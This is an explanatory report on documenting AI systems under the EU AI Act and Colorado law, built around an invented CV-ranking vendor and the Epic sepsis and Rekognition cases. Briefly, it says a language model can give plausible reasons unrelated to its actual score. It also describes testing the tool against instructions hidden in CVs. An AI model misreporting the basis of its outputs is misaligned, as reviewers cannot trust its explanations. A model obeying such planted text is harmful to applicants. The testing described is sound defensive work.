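The consultation closed on 23 July, and no final version appeared to have been published by early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But regulators will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a vendor that departs from it should record why.

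### Finding foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The user need not intend harm, and a typical case is a tired recruiter who stops reading early.

One way to find such cases is to change one part of the purpose statement at a time. What if the user is a line manager instead of a recruiter? What if the people being ranked already work for the company, or the employer receives ten times as many applications? Safety engineers in the chemical industry use a similar method, called a hazard and operability study, in which they apply words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to each part of a process.

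The team then asks which of these changes would save a customer time or money, because people are most likely to gradually adopt those uses. It should check its guesses against support requests, usage logs, complaints and incident reports. Sales staff are also a good source, since they hear what customers hope to do with the product. The team should record which cases it considered too unlikely to act on, and why, so it can reopen them if the evidence changes.

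Each remaining case needs a response, in Article 9's order of design, controls and then information. The invented vendor finds three cases:

| Misuse | Response |
|---|---|
| Recruiters stop at the fiftieth name | Design it out: show the top quarter in random order, without rank numbers |
| A manager ranks current staff to choose redundancies | Restrict it: accept only applications submitted for an open vacancy, and forbid the use in the contract |
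| An employer uses the tool for receptionists | Warn of it: display the limits of testing whenever a recruiter creates a vacancy |

The first response works even if recruiters ignore the instructions. If they still read only 50 applications, they read a random 50 of the top 1,000. On average, the ratio between men's and women's chances of being read will match the ratio the vendor has tested for the whole top quarter. The recruiters will still miss many qualified people because they read only 50 of 4,000 applications, and the employer loses the fine ordering it may have thought it was buying. The vendor can rewrite its first exclusion, because stopping early no longer takes the tool outside the tested conditions in the same way.

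The warning about receptionists is the weakest of the three responses. The vendor chose it because job titles vary too much for software to block the wrong ones reliably. The vendor should check the logs after a few months, and if many customers ignore the warning, it should test the tool on those jobs or require customers to get its approval for each new type of vacancy. A developer should not keep calling a use misuse when it knows most of its customers use the product that way and is happy to keep selling it to them.

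### Whether a developer can write its way out

A developer might state a narrow purpose to escape the high-risk duties and then sell the product for wider use. The invented vendor could describe its tool as a CV organiser, which the draft guidelines treat as exempt, while its sales staff demonstrate the ranking feature.

The rule on advertising works well against this plain form of the trick, because the demonstration is itself evidence of the intended purpose. Splitting the product into an "organiser" and a separate "scorer" would not help either, because the European Commission would assess them as a single system if together they materially influence a hiring decision. Authorities can order a developer to correct a wrong classification, and can impose penalties if the developer misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

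These answers depend on someone finding the evidence. Developers assess their own systems, and a remark in a video call may not be recorded. A customer who likes the ranking function has little reason to report it, and the rejected applicants did not see the demonstration.

The rule on foreseeable misuse has a more basic gap, because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. A developer that keeps its product out of that category avoids the duty to look for misuse, and misuse by customers does not automatically change the category. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse does not, in itself, form part of the intended purpose. A developer that does not advertise its CV organiser for screening people out could therefore know that some employers use it that way and still have no duty under Article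 9 to act. A deployer can close part of this gap by asking for a list of foreseeable misuses before it buys any system that affects decisions about people, whatever the system's legal category.

Developers of high-risk tools can also abuse a narrow purpose by writing conditions that no customer will meet and then blaming the customer when something goes wrong. The invented vendor would be doing this if it told employers to read 1,000 applications while knowing that they read 50. Article 9 does help here, because the vendor must deal with the misuse it can foresee.

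### The complaint that the draft goes too far

Software companies have the opposite worry. BSA, a lobby group for business software companies, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that paragraph 12 turns a test of purpose into a "capability test". A general assistant can be used for almost anything, and no developer can technically block every high-risk use. BSA wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses. Its earlier reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), goes further and says the draft would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems.

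In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission asks developers to limit or exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documents, but does not require them to make every such use impossible. It also explains that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder. Most ordinary chatbots with a limited job are not high-risk either, including those that explain a university's admission rules, help visitors use a court's website or tell voters where to vote.

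The complaint is stronger for general assistants, such as those that companies buy for all their staff. These are sold mainly on being useful for almost everything, so they nearly always meet the draft's condition of broad presentation. The outcome then depends on the exclusions, and the Commission gives little guidance on how much is enough. One of its few examples is a chatbot that replies that it cannot give voting advice. That safeguard is part of the product's behaviour, so a developer may reasonably wonder whether written exclusions alone would be enough.

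The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues in its consultation reply, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that paragraph 12 makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse. It requests sample wording, positive and negative examples, and a checklist of the minimum information a purpose statement needs. The Commission could grant all of this without weakening the rule. DIHK also wants customer-support chatbots listed as falling outside the separate rules for AI in regulated products when they perform no safety function.

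Much of the dispute is about which company should carry the provider's duties. If an assistant's purpose includes hiring, its developer carries them. If the developer has credibly excluded hiring and an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer may become the provider under Article 25. BSA prefers to place the duties on the employer, arguing that the developer may be unable to see or control what its customers do. That is fair when the developer really has excluded hiring, but much less fair to an employer that bought the assistant because an advertisement showed it shortlisting candidates, and that lacks the test results and model access a provider needs.

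## Reporting test results that a deployer can apply

An employer can learn from a purpose statement where it may use a tool, but it also needs to know how often the tool will be wrong there. A vendor may give only one number, such as "90% accurate". EU law will require developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, but a single figure is of little use to a deployer. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a tool gets right, so it depends on how common each kind of case is. If only 5% of applicants are qualified, a program that rejects everybody is 95% accurate.

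### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Three other measures are more useful to the invented employer:

- sensitivity is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool flags as qualified;
- specificity is the share of unqualified applicants whom it leaves unflagged;
- positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged applicants who really are qualified.

A recruiter who sees a flag mostly wants to know the PPV. It depends on the base rate, which here means the share of all applicants who are qualified:

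PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of applicants whom the tool flags correctly. The bottom adds those it flags wrongly.

Suppose the hypothetical vendor offers a setting that flags every applicant above a chosen score, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Two employers each receive 1,000 applications.

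| | 30% qualified | 5% qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 270 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicants | 700 | 950 |
| Flagged wrongly | 70 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 340 | 140 |
| PPV | 79% | 32% |

The tool is 90% accurate for both employers, but at the second, about two in three flagged applicants are unqualified. The vendor's first release test shows the same effect. Sensitivity was 92%, but only 184 of the 450 people in the top quarter were qualified, a PPV of 41%.

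The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across employers. They often vary, because a pool with few qualified applicants usually differs in other ways too.

### What a usable report contains

| Item | What the invented vendor should state |
|---|---|
| Test population | Where the applications came from, their dates and number, the kinds of job, and the share of applicants who were qualified |
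| Threshold | The score above which the tool flags someone, with sensitivity, specificity and PPV at that score and several others |
| Results by group | The same figures for men, women and people with long career gaps, with the number of people in each group |
| Input conditions | The languages, file types and lengths tested, and how the tool copes with scanned CVs |
| Consistency over repeated runs | How often the same application gets the same result |
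| Known causes of decline | Changes that make the tool less accurate, such as a new kind of job or a new language model |

The vendor should also say who decided which applicants were qualified, and how. Much of the best-known dispute about a developer's test results came from disagreement over a similar definition.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

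In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used. They reviewed the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The PPV was 12%, so clinicians would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

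The team also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan result was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and its analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted, since those alerts add little to what clinicians already know.

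Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with a model built from many decision trees, and each hospital could tune the new model on its own past patients (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic also trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis.

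Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, but when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

The headline figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A hospital that reads only the AUROC would not learn that the model gives no reliable warning for these patients.

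In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and New Hampshire without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the test population had gone home from the emergency department without being admitted, and such patients are mostly easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Fewer patients met the definition of sepsis used for US hospital quality reporting, and this lower base rate reduced the PPV from 11% to 7% even though the AUROC rose to 0.94.

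| Validation | Version | Hospital visits or stays | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The PPVs are not directly comparable, because each comes from a different threshold and the studies defined sepsis differently.

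*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The reply is fair but incomplete, because by Epic's own count more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

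The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A higher base rate would normally raise the PPV, but sepsis was also harder to predict in these patients. A hospital therefore cannot get a reliable PPV just by putting its own base rate into the formula.

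### Rekognition and the default threshold

Amazon's Rekognition software compares two faces and gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer sets the threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default settings, to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. The software falsely matched 28 members (ACLU of Northern California, *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots*). In a post excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amazon replied that the default confidence threshold of 80% suited many general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%. Amazon then ran its own test on a collection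 30 times larger and reported no misidentifications (Route Fifty, *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018).

Amazon was right that the threshold mattered, but the ACLU had tested the default setting, and Amazon's advice to police was inconsistent. *About-Face*, an analysis by the US government watchdog group POGO, cites an earlier Amazon blog post that showed a police use with an 85% threshold. On the day the ACLU published its results, an Amazon spokesperson recommended at least 95% while the company's blog recommended 99%. Amazon had also helped a police department in Oregon set up a system that showed the five closest faces, however low their scores.

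Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now recommends a threshold of 99% where highly accurate matches are important and says 80% may be acceptable for a personal photo collection. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* adds that police should use the software only to narrow the field for a human to review. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a service card for the version current in October 2024, also reports a moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. For identity checks, the service card gives 95 as an example of a high threshold, while *The Facts on Facial Recognition* uses 99% for checking an employee's face against a badge.

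The card is otherwise a good model for a test report. It describes unsuitable images, explains how to choose a threshold, and warns that results may drift when the images or the service change. It also gives results from an outside laboratory, which tested six groups defined by skin tone and gender with clear, well-lit photos and a threshold of 95. In the worst-performing group, the software correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs showing different people.

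Deployers need to account for base rates even with that figure. It implies 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, so one search of a million faces would produce about one false match on average. If the person is not in the collection, every match is false. A developer can reduce the danger by shipping the system without a default threshold, so that each customer has to choose one for its own use.

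### Consistency over repeated runs

A language model's answer can change when a question is repeated or slightly reworded. Asking each question only once hides this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by running 544 questions six times each on 18 models. Most people find the questions easy, and they are grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

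The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

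If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question would reveal the intermittent errors but not the consistent ones.

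These percentages do not apply to a hiring tool. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A hiring tool may do better if it reads typed CVs, or worse if it reads scanned CVs as images.

The invented vendor can use this method by running 200 applications five times each without changes, then repeating the test after harmless edits such as reordering the sections or changing the font. The vendor should report how many applicants crossed the threshold in either direction, since they would have been treated differently for no good reason. Consistent results don't prove that the tool is accurate, because a tool that marks down every career gap would also be consistent.

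### Running a local check

Before relying on the tool, the employer should test it on its own applicants:

1. Draw a random sample of recent applications, including ones the tool would reject.
2. Label each applicant as qualified or not by the rule the vendor used in its release test.
3. Run the tool silently, with the same model version and settings that recruiters will use.
4. Count the correct and wrong flags, then calculate sensitivity, specificity and PPV, overall and by group.
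5. If the threshold needs changing, choose the new one on half of the sample and test it on the other half.

Suppose the employer labels 200 applications and the tool is right on 180 of them, or 90%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 4 percentage points, so the tool's true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

The employer may also want to know whether the tool does worse on its own applicants than the 90% the vendor reported. The last column below gives the smallest real drop from 90% that a check of each size would detect about four times in five.

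| Labelled applications | Margin at 90% accuracy | Detectable fall from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.2 points | About 6 points |
| 865 | ±2.0 points | About 3 points |
| 1,860 | ±1.4 points | About 2 points |
| 3,460 | ±1.0 point | About 1.5 points |

A sample of 200 can therefore reveal that a tool fails badly on the employer's applicants, but it cannot show that the tool works as well as it did for the vendor. Comparing two separate samples takes even more cases. To detect a two-point fall after an update, the employer would need about 3,800 applications in each sample. It would usually need far fewer if it ran both versions on the same applications.

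The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many qualified people are in the sample. If 5% of applicants are qualified, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them. Finding nine of the ten gives a sensitivity of 90%, with a plausible range from 60% to 98%. The employer can improve its estimate of PPV by labelling more flagged applications. To improve its estimate of sensitivity, it must also label many unflagged ones and weight the results to match the real mix of applicants. A statistician can calculate how many applications to label in advance, as Dutta and colleagues did using a published method for prediction models.

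Results by group need even larger samples, and a small employer may never have enough applicants. It could ask the vendor to combine local checks from several customers, provided those customers hire for similar jobs and label applicants the same way.

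## Writing the instructions for use

The hypothetical vendor now has a statement of purpose and test results, but it still has to tell the employer's staff who should check the tool's output, what evidence to look at and when to switch the tool off. These directions belong in the instructions for use, the document a developer supplies with a system.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions for use for high-risk systems. They must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents required as of 27 July 2026. Colorado has its own list in the enacted text of Senate Bill 26-189.

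| Subject | EU AI Act, Article 13 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name and contact details | Name, which rejected applicants may request from the deployer |
| Purpose | Intended purpose | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses |
| Test results | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Not listed |
| Risks | Known or foreseeable, including from foreseeable misuse | Known limitations, known risks and when not to use the tool |
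| Explanation | How to interpret the output, and what the system can explain | What the deployer needs for its own notices |
| Specific groups | Performance, when appropriate | Not listed |
| Data | Input requirements or details of the data sets, when appropriate | Categories of training data, as far as known |
| Changes | Those planned at the first conformity assessment | Notice of material updates |
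| Oversight | Measures for human oversight, including technical ones | Directions for use, monitoring and meaningful human review |
| Upkeep | Computing resources, lifetime and maintenance | Not listed |
| Logs | How to collect, store and interpret them, where relevant | Not listed |

A vendor could satisfy Colorado's list without giving any test results. It must disclose the limitations it knows of, but a vendor that has never compared results for men and women may not know of any.

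The repealed act was stricter. It would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Developers would also have had to document how they evaluated a system for performance and discrimination, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, and report discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. The 2026 act contains none of these duties, so an employer in Denver that wants test results by group has to ask for them or buy from a vendor that writes one set of instructions to the EU's standard.

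### Identity, purpose, test results and input data

The entry on identity should give the exact version and a contact who can act during a hiring round. A vendor outside the EU also names its authorised representative there. The vendor can copy the statement of purpose it has already written, including the excluded uses and the reasons for them.

The accuracy entry should describe the test and the results a deployer can expect. It should give those results as counts where possible, because many people find "16 of 220" easier to understand than a miss rate. Robustness means harmless differences do not change the result, and cybersecurity here includes attempts by applicants to manipulate the ranking. The input data entry describes what the tool can read and what to do with everything else.

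The invented vendor's specimen begins:

> This guide covers version 3.2. If something goes wrong during a hiring round, call the support desk, which can suspend ranking at any hour. We tested this version on 2,000 past applications for customer-service jobs. The top quarter of its ranking included 204 of the 220 qualified people and 296 people who were not qualified. We ran 200 applications five times each, and seven of them moved into or out of the top quarter. We hid instructions to the software in 100 CVs, and the tool caught 94. Use typed CVs in English, up to six pages long. We have not tested scanned CVs, so read those yourself.

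### Risks, specific groups and explanations

The developer should base the entry on risks on its hazard log and state what to do about each one. A recruiter who reads "Results may vary for non-traditional candidates" can't tell which candidates are meant or what to do. Article 13 requires results by group only "when appropriate", but they are always appropriate for a tool used to decide whose application gets read.

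The hiring tool shows a short reason for its score beside each application, such as "five years in a call centre". A language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the score, so the vendor should test whether the stated reasons affect the scores and report the result.

> The tool put 26% of men and 24% of women in the top quarter. It found 35 of the 40 qualified people with career gaps of more than two years, and 169 of the other 180 qualified people. Because 40 people is a small group, the true rate for people with such gaps could be anywhere from 74% to 95%. The reason shown beside an application is only a hint. When we deleted the item it named from 200 applications, the score fell in 158.

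The Denver office also needs wording for the notices it owes rejected applicants. It has 30 days after the decision to send one, in plain language, with directions for requesting details of the tool and of the personal data used. The employer owes these details only as far as the developer has supplied them. The vendor can draft the notice:

> Our software compared your application with the job description and did not place it in the top quarter. No recruiter read your application. You can ask for details of the software, correct your personal data, or ask for a person to review the decision.

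Some employers will want to cut the second sentence, but applicants have little reason to ask for a review if they do not know that nobody read their application. The attorney general's rules on the content of these notices are due by 1 January 2027.

### Whether disclosure gives away trade secrets

Most of the specimen would be of little use to competitors, though developers may object that the entries on explanations and training data would help them. For example, a competitor who learns that the tool missed 5 of 40 people with long career gaps is no closer to building a rival tool. Deployers need to know how a system behaves, and they can learn that without seeing its code.

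The objection is stronger in some cases. A detailed list of scoring factors would help applicants game the ranking if it leaked, and a description of the training data could reveal a confidential supplier. Colorado lets developers protect trade secrets, and a human reviewer is entitled to know the principal factors behind an output but not the source code or model weights. A developer that withholds information must tell the deployer that it has done so. This requirement appears in the paragraph on information for the deployer's notices, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to the other documents. It would be safer to tell the deployer about every omission.

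Article 13 has no exemption for trade secrets. A developer can still choose how much detail to give, and can put sensitive material in a confidential annex for the few people at the deployer who need it. The invented vendor adds one line to its guide: "We have withheld the weight of each scoring factor."

### Who reviews, with what authority, on what evidence and in how much time

The entry on human oversight is the hardest to write well. The instruction "A human must review all outputs" leaves the employer to work out all the important details, and a tired recruiter could comply with it by clicking "approve" 1,000 times.

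Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is a better starting point. It requires the deployer to designate a trained reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's intended use, material limitations, the kinds of input it uses and the main factors behind the result.

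For a hiring tool, the primary evidence is the application itself, not the tool's summary. The training should test whether a recruiter can disagree with the tool. The invented vendor's course ends with ten applications, three of which the tool has judged badly, and recruiters pass if they spot at least two of those three.

The definition does not mention time, but a reviewer needs time to do everything else it requires. When the vendor timed experienced recruiters, they needed about four minutes per application. In a round of 4,000 applications, recruiters would read the 1,000 in the top quarter and, at the vendor's request, 100 from the remainder, which would take about 73 hours. The employer's recruiters now read 50, which takes less than three and a half hours. If the vendor leaves out the 73-hour estimate, the employer will discover the workload after buying the tool and will probably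 cut the reading.

Most applicants outside the top quarter still receive no human review at all. In Colorado, a rejected applicant may ask for one, and the employer must provide it to the extent commercially reasonable. If 80 people ask and each review takes 15 minutes, the employer needs another 20 hours. The instructions should cover both kinds of review:

> Only recruiters who have passed our course may review applications. Read the top quarter in the order shown, and 100 applications that the tool draws at random from the rest. Allow four minutes for each application you read. In a round of 4,000, you would read 1,100 applications, which takes about 73 hours. If time runs short, finish the random 100 first. Read the CV and covering letter before you open the tool's reasons. You may invite or reject anyone, and you do not need permission to disagree with the tool. Write one line giving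 your reason. If a rejected applicant asks for a review, give the application to a recruiter who has not seen it. Hide the tool's result, allow 15 minutes, and let that recruiter offer an interview.

The one-line reasons are worth the effort because they show later whether the reviews changed anything. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health AI, describes a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in which software screens requests to cover treatments. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Some of those may have been doubtful cases that the software was meant to pass on, so the difference is not an error rate. Without the record, nobody outside the pilot would know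 how much depended on the clinicians.

### When to stop

Developers often write stop conditions for engineers. A recruiter cannot act on "discontinue use if model performance degrades materially", because it doesn't describe anything a recruiter would see. A usable condition describes something the user can see, gives a number if one is needed, and names the action and the person who may take it.

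Recruiters can count the qualified applicants in the random sample. In the vendor's test, 16 of the 1,500 applicants outside the top quarter were qualified, or about 1%, so a random sample of 100 would usually include at most two. The vendor tells recruiters to stop if they find five.

| Share of people outside the top quarter who are qualified | Chance of finding five or more in a sample of 100 |
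|---|---|
| 1%, as in the test | Less than 1 in 200 |
| 5% | 56% |
| 8% | 91% |

The rule detects a serious failure but could easily miss a moderate one in a single round, so the head of recruitment should also add up the results of several rounds. A limit of three would catch more failures, but it would also raise a false alarm in about one round in eleven, and recruiters might learn to ignore the alarms.

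> | What you see | What to do |
> |---|---|
> | You would interview five or more of the random 100 people | Press Pause and call support |
> | A version number other than 3.2 | Press Pause and wait until the head of recruitment has our notice of the change |
> | The same reason beside most applications | Press Pause and call support |
> | A CV with text addressed to the software | Set it aside and judge it yourself |
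>
> Any recruiter may press Pause without asking. Only the head of recruitment may restart ranking, and only after we have explained the fault in writing. Until then, draw applications at random and read as many as you can.

The last sentence matters because few people will stop using a tool if they have no other way to finish the job. Reading a random 1,000 applications is a poor substitute for reading 4,000, but it is fairer than relying on a faulty ranking.

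Recruiters cannot see some faults in the tool. For example, they cannot tell from one list of names that it has begun to select fewer women. The vendor should have the software calculate selection rates where the employer lawfully holds the data, and show a plain warning when they fall below the release criterion.

### Planned changes, upkeep and logs

Article 13 also requires the developer to describe changes that it planned at the first conformity assessment. A good entry gives the date, what will change and the limits within which the results must stay. An employer who is told only "We continually improve our models" can't tell a planned change from an unexpected one.

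The upkeep entry covers computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance, including how often each task is due and who does it. For an online tool, the resources are trivial, but the expected lifetime needs more thought because the vendor depends on a language model that its maker may retire.

The developer should explain how to export logs, what each field means and how long the vendor keeps them. Colorado deployers must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, so an employer could violate this requirement if the vendor deletes its logs after one year.

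> Each January we will reset the score needed to enter the top quarter, using the same method as before. We will release the change only if the tool still misses no more than 10% of qualified applicants in our test. The tool needs only a web browser. We will support version 3.2 until 31 December 2028. Once a year, label 200 of your own applications and compare your results with ours. Export the log after every round, because we delete it after 12 months. The log records the tool's version, where the tool placed each application, and each recruiter's decision and reason.

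### Making the text usable

Long instructions may protect the developer more than they inform the deployer. An extra warning takes almost no effort to write, and the developer's lawyers can point to it after an accident. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue that compulsory disclosure usually fails because people do not read it, understand it or use it to make decisions.

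The criticism fits many product manuals, and Article 13 leaves some room for the problem by demanding text that is both concise and complete. Professional deployers are better placed than ordinary consumers, since an employer can pay someone to read 30 pages before it buys. A recruiter in the middle of a hiring round has no more time than anyone else. The developer can deal with this by dividing the material by reader:

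- a single screen for recruiters, with the reading order, the stop conditions and the Pause button;
- a few pages for the head of recruitment, on training, staffing, reviews and upkeep;
- a full reference for the governance team and lawyers, with the test methods and results by group.

The layers of the instructions must agree, and the single screen must include anything a recruiter needs to act safely. A developer that mentions the system's weakness with career gaps only on page 27 of the reference has disclosed it without telling the recruiters who could allow for it.

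Plain language mostly means naming the person and the action. "Caution should be exercised with non-native document formats" becomes "If a CV is a scan, read it yourself." The editor can also test each warning by asking what a recruiter would do differently after reading it. If the recruiter would do nothing differently, the warning serves only a legal purpose, and the editor should move it to the reference or cut it.

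The developer then has to test the text on real deployers. The EU already requires manufacturers to test medicine leaflets on potential users in a similar way. Under the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline for medicines, a leaflet is satisfactory if 90% of participants can find the requested information and 90% of those can show that they understand it.

For an AI tool, the test should also measure what people do. The invented vendor gives 20 recruiters from customer companies a practice round with six strong candidates planted in the random sample. Eighteen can find the stop rule when asked, so the instructions would have passed a reading test, but only 11 press Pause. Most of the others say they thought they needed a manager's approval. The vendor adds the words "without asking" beside the button and repeats the test with new recruiters.

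### The state of the standards

The European standards bodies are drafting a transparency standard, prEN 18229-2. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It was still a draft on 3 November 2026, according to *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a draft edition for January 2027. That page still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency, so buyers would do better to search for the draft by number.

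Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists companion drafts on logging and human oversight as under development. Developers can use the drafts as guidance, but following them does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

IEC/IEEE 82079-1, whose second edition dates from 2019, is a general standard for instructions, covering products from tins of paint to industrial plant. It requires writers to identify their readers and those readers' tasks, and it sets principles such as completeness, conciseness and consistency. It is a good guide to structure and testing, but it was not written for products whose error rates vary between customers.

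In its "zero drafts" project, NIST writes early text for standards and passes it to private standards bodies to finish. In 2025 it published an extended outline for a standard on documenting AI models and data sets. The outline is a proposal for discussion, so a contract that requires "compliance with NIST's documentation standard" would refer to a standard that does not yet exist.

### The US health-software label

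Since January 2025, the United States has required developers of federally certified health-record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The attributes cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use, risks, training data, performance and maintenance plans. The list includes funding, which Article 13 does not require, but omits who should review an alert and when a hospital should stop using the tool.

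The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove the requirement. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but cut only 14. It still dropped the attributes, as planned. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or carry out the related risk management. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department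 of Health and Human Services*.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the attributes, and that some replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. Both claims about readership can be true. A committee choosing a sepsis tool may need the attributes only once a year, so how often clinicians open them is weak evidence of their value to the committee. A count of the tools that hospitals had rejected or restricted because of the attributes would have been better evidence for either side. ONC could have dropped the display for clinicians and kept the documents for hospitals.

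Colorado's act will not fill the gap for its hospitals. Its documentation duties do not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, or to suppliers' services for them, except in decisions about employment. So a Denver hospital will be entitled to a developer's documents for the software that ranks its job applicants, but not for the software that predicts sepsis in its patients. The hospital should save the current attributes before 28 December and require the same list in its next purchase contract.

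## Documenting a general-purpose model for companies that build on it

The invented vendor could write instructions for its hiring tool because it knew what the tool was for, but the company that supplies the tool's language model does not know what all its customers will build. They may use the same model for hiring tools, tutoring apps and programs that summarise medical notes, so the company cannot name one kind of user or one condition for stopping. It also cannot test every setting, because many of those products do not exist when it releases the model.

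Several companies may also stand between the model developer and the applicant, including a cloud company from which the vendor buys access to the model. A warning from the model developer protects the applicant only if each company passes it on. The model developer therefore writes mainly for engineers at other companies, who must turn facts about the model into instructions for a particular use.

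### What the AI Act requires

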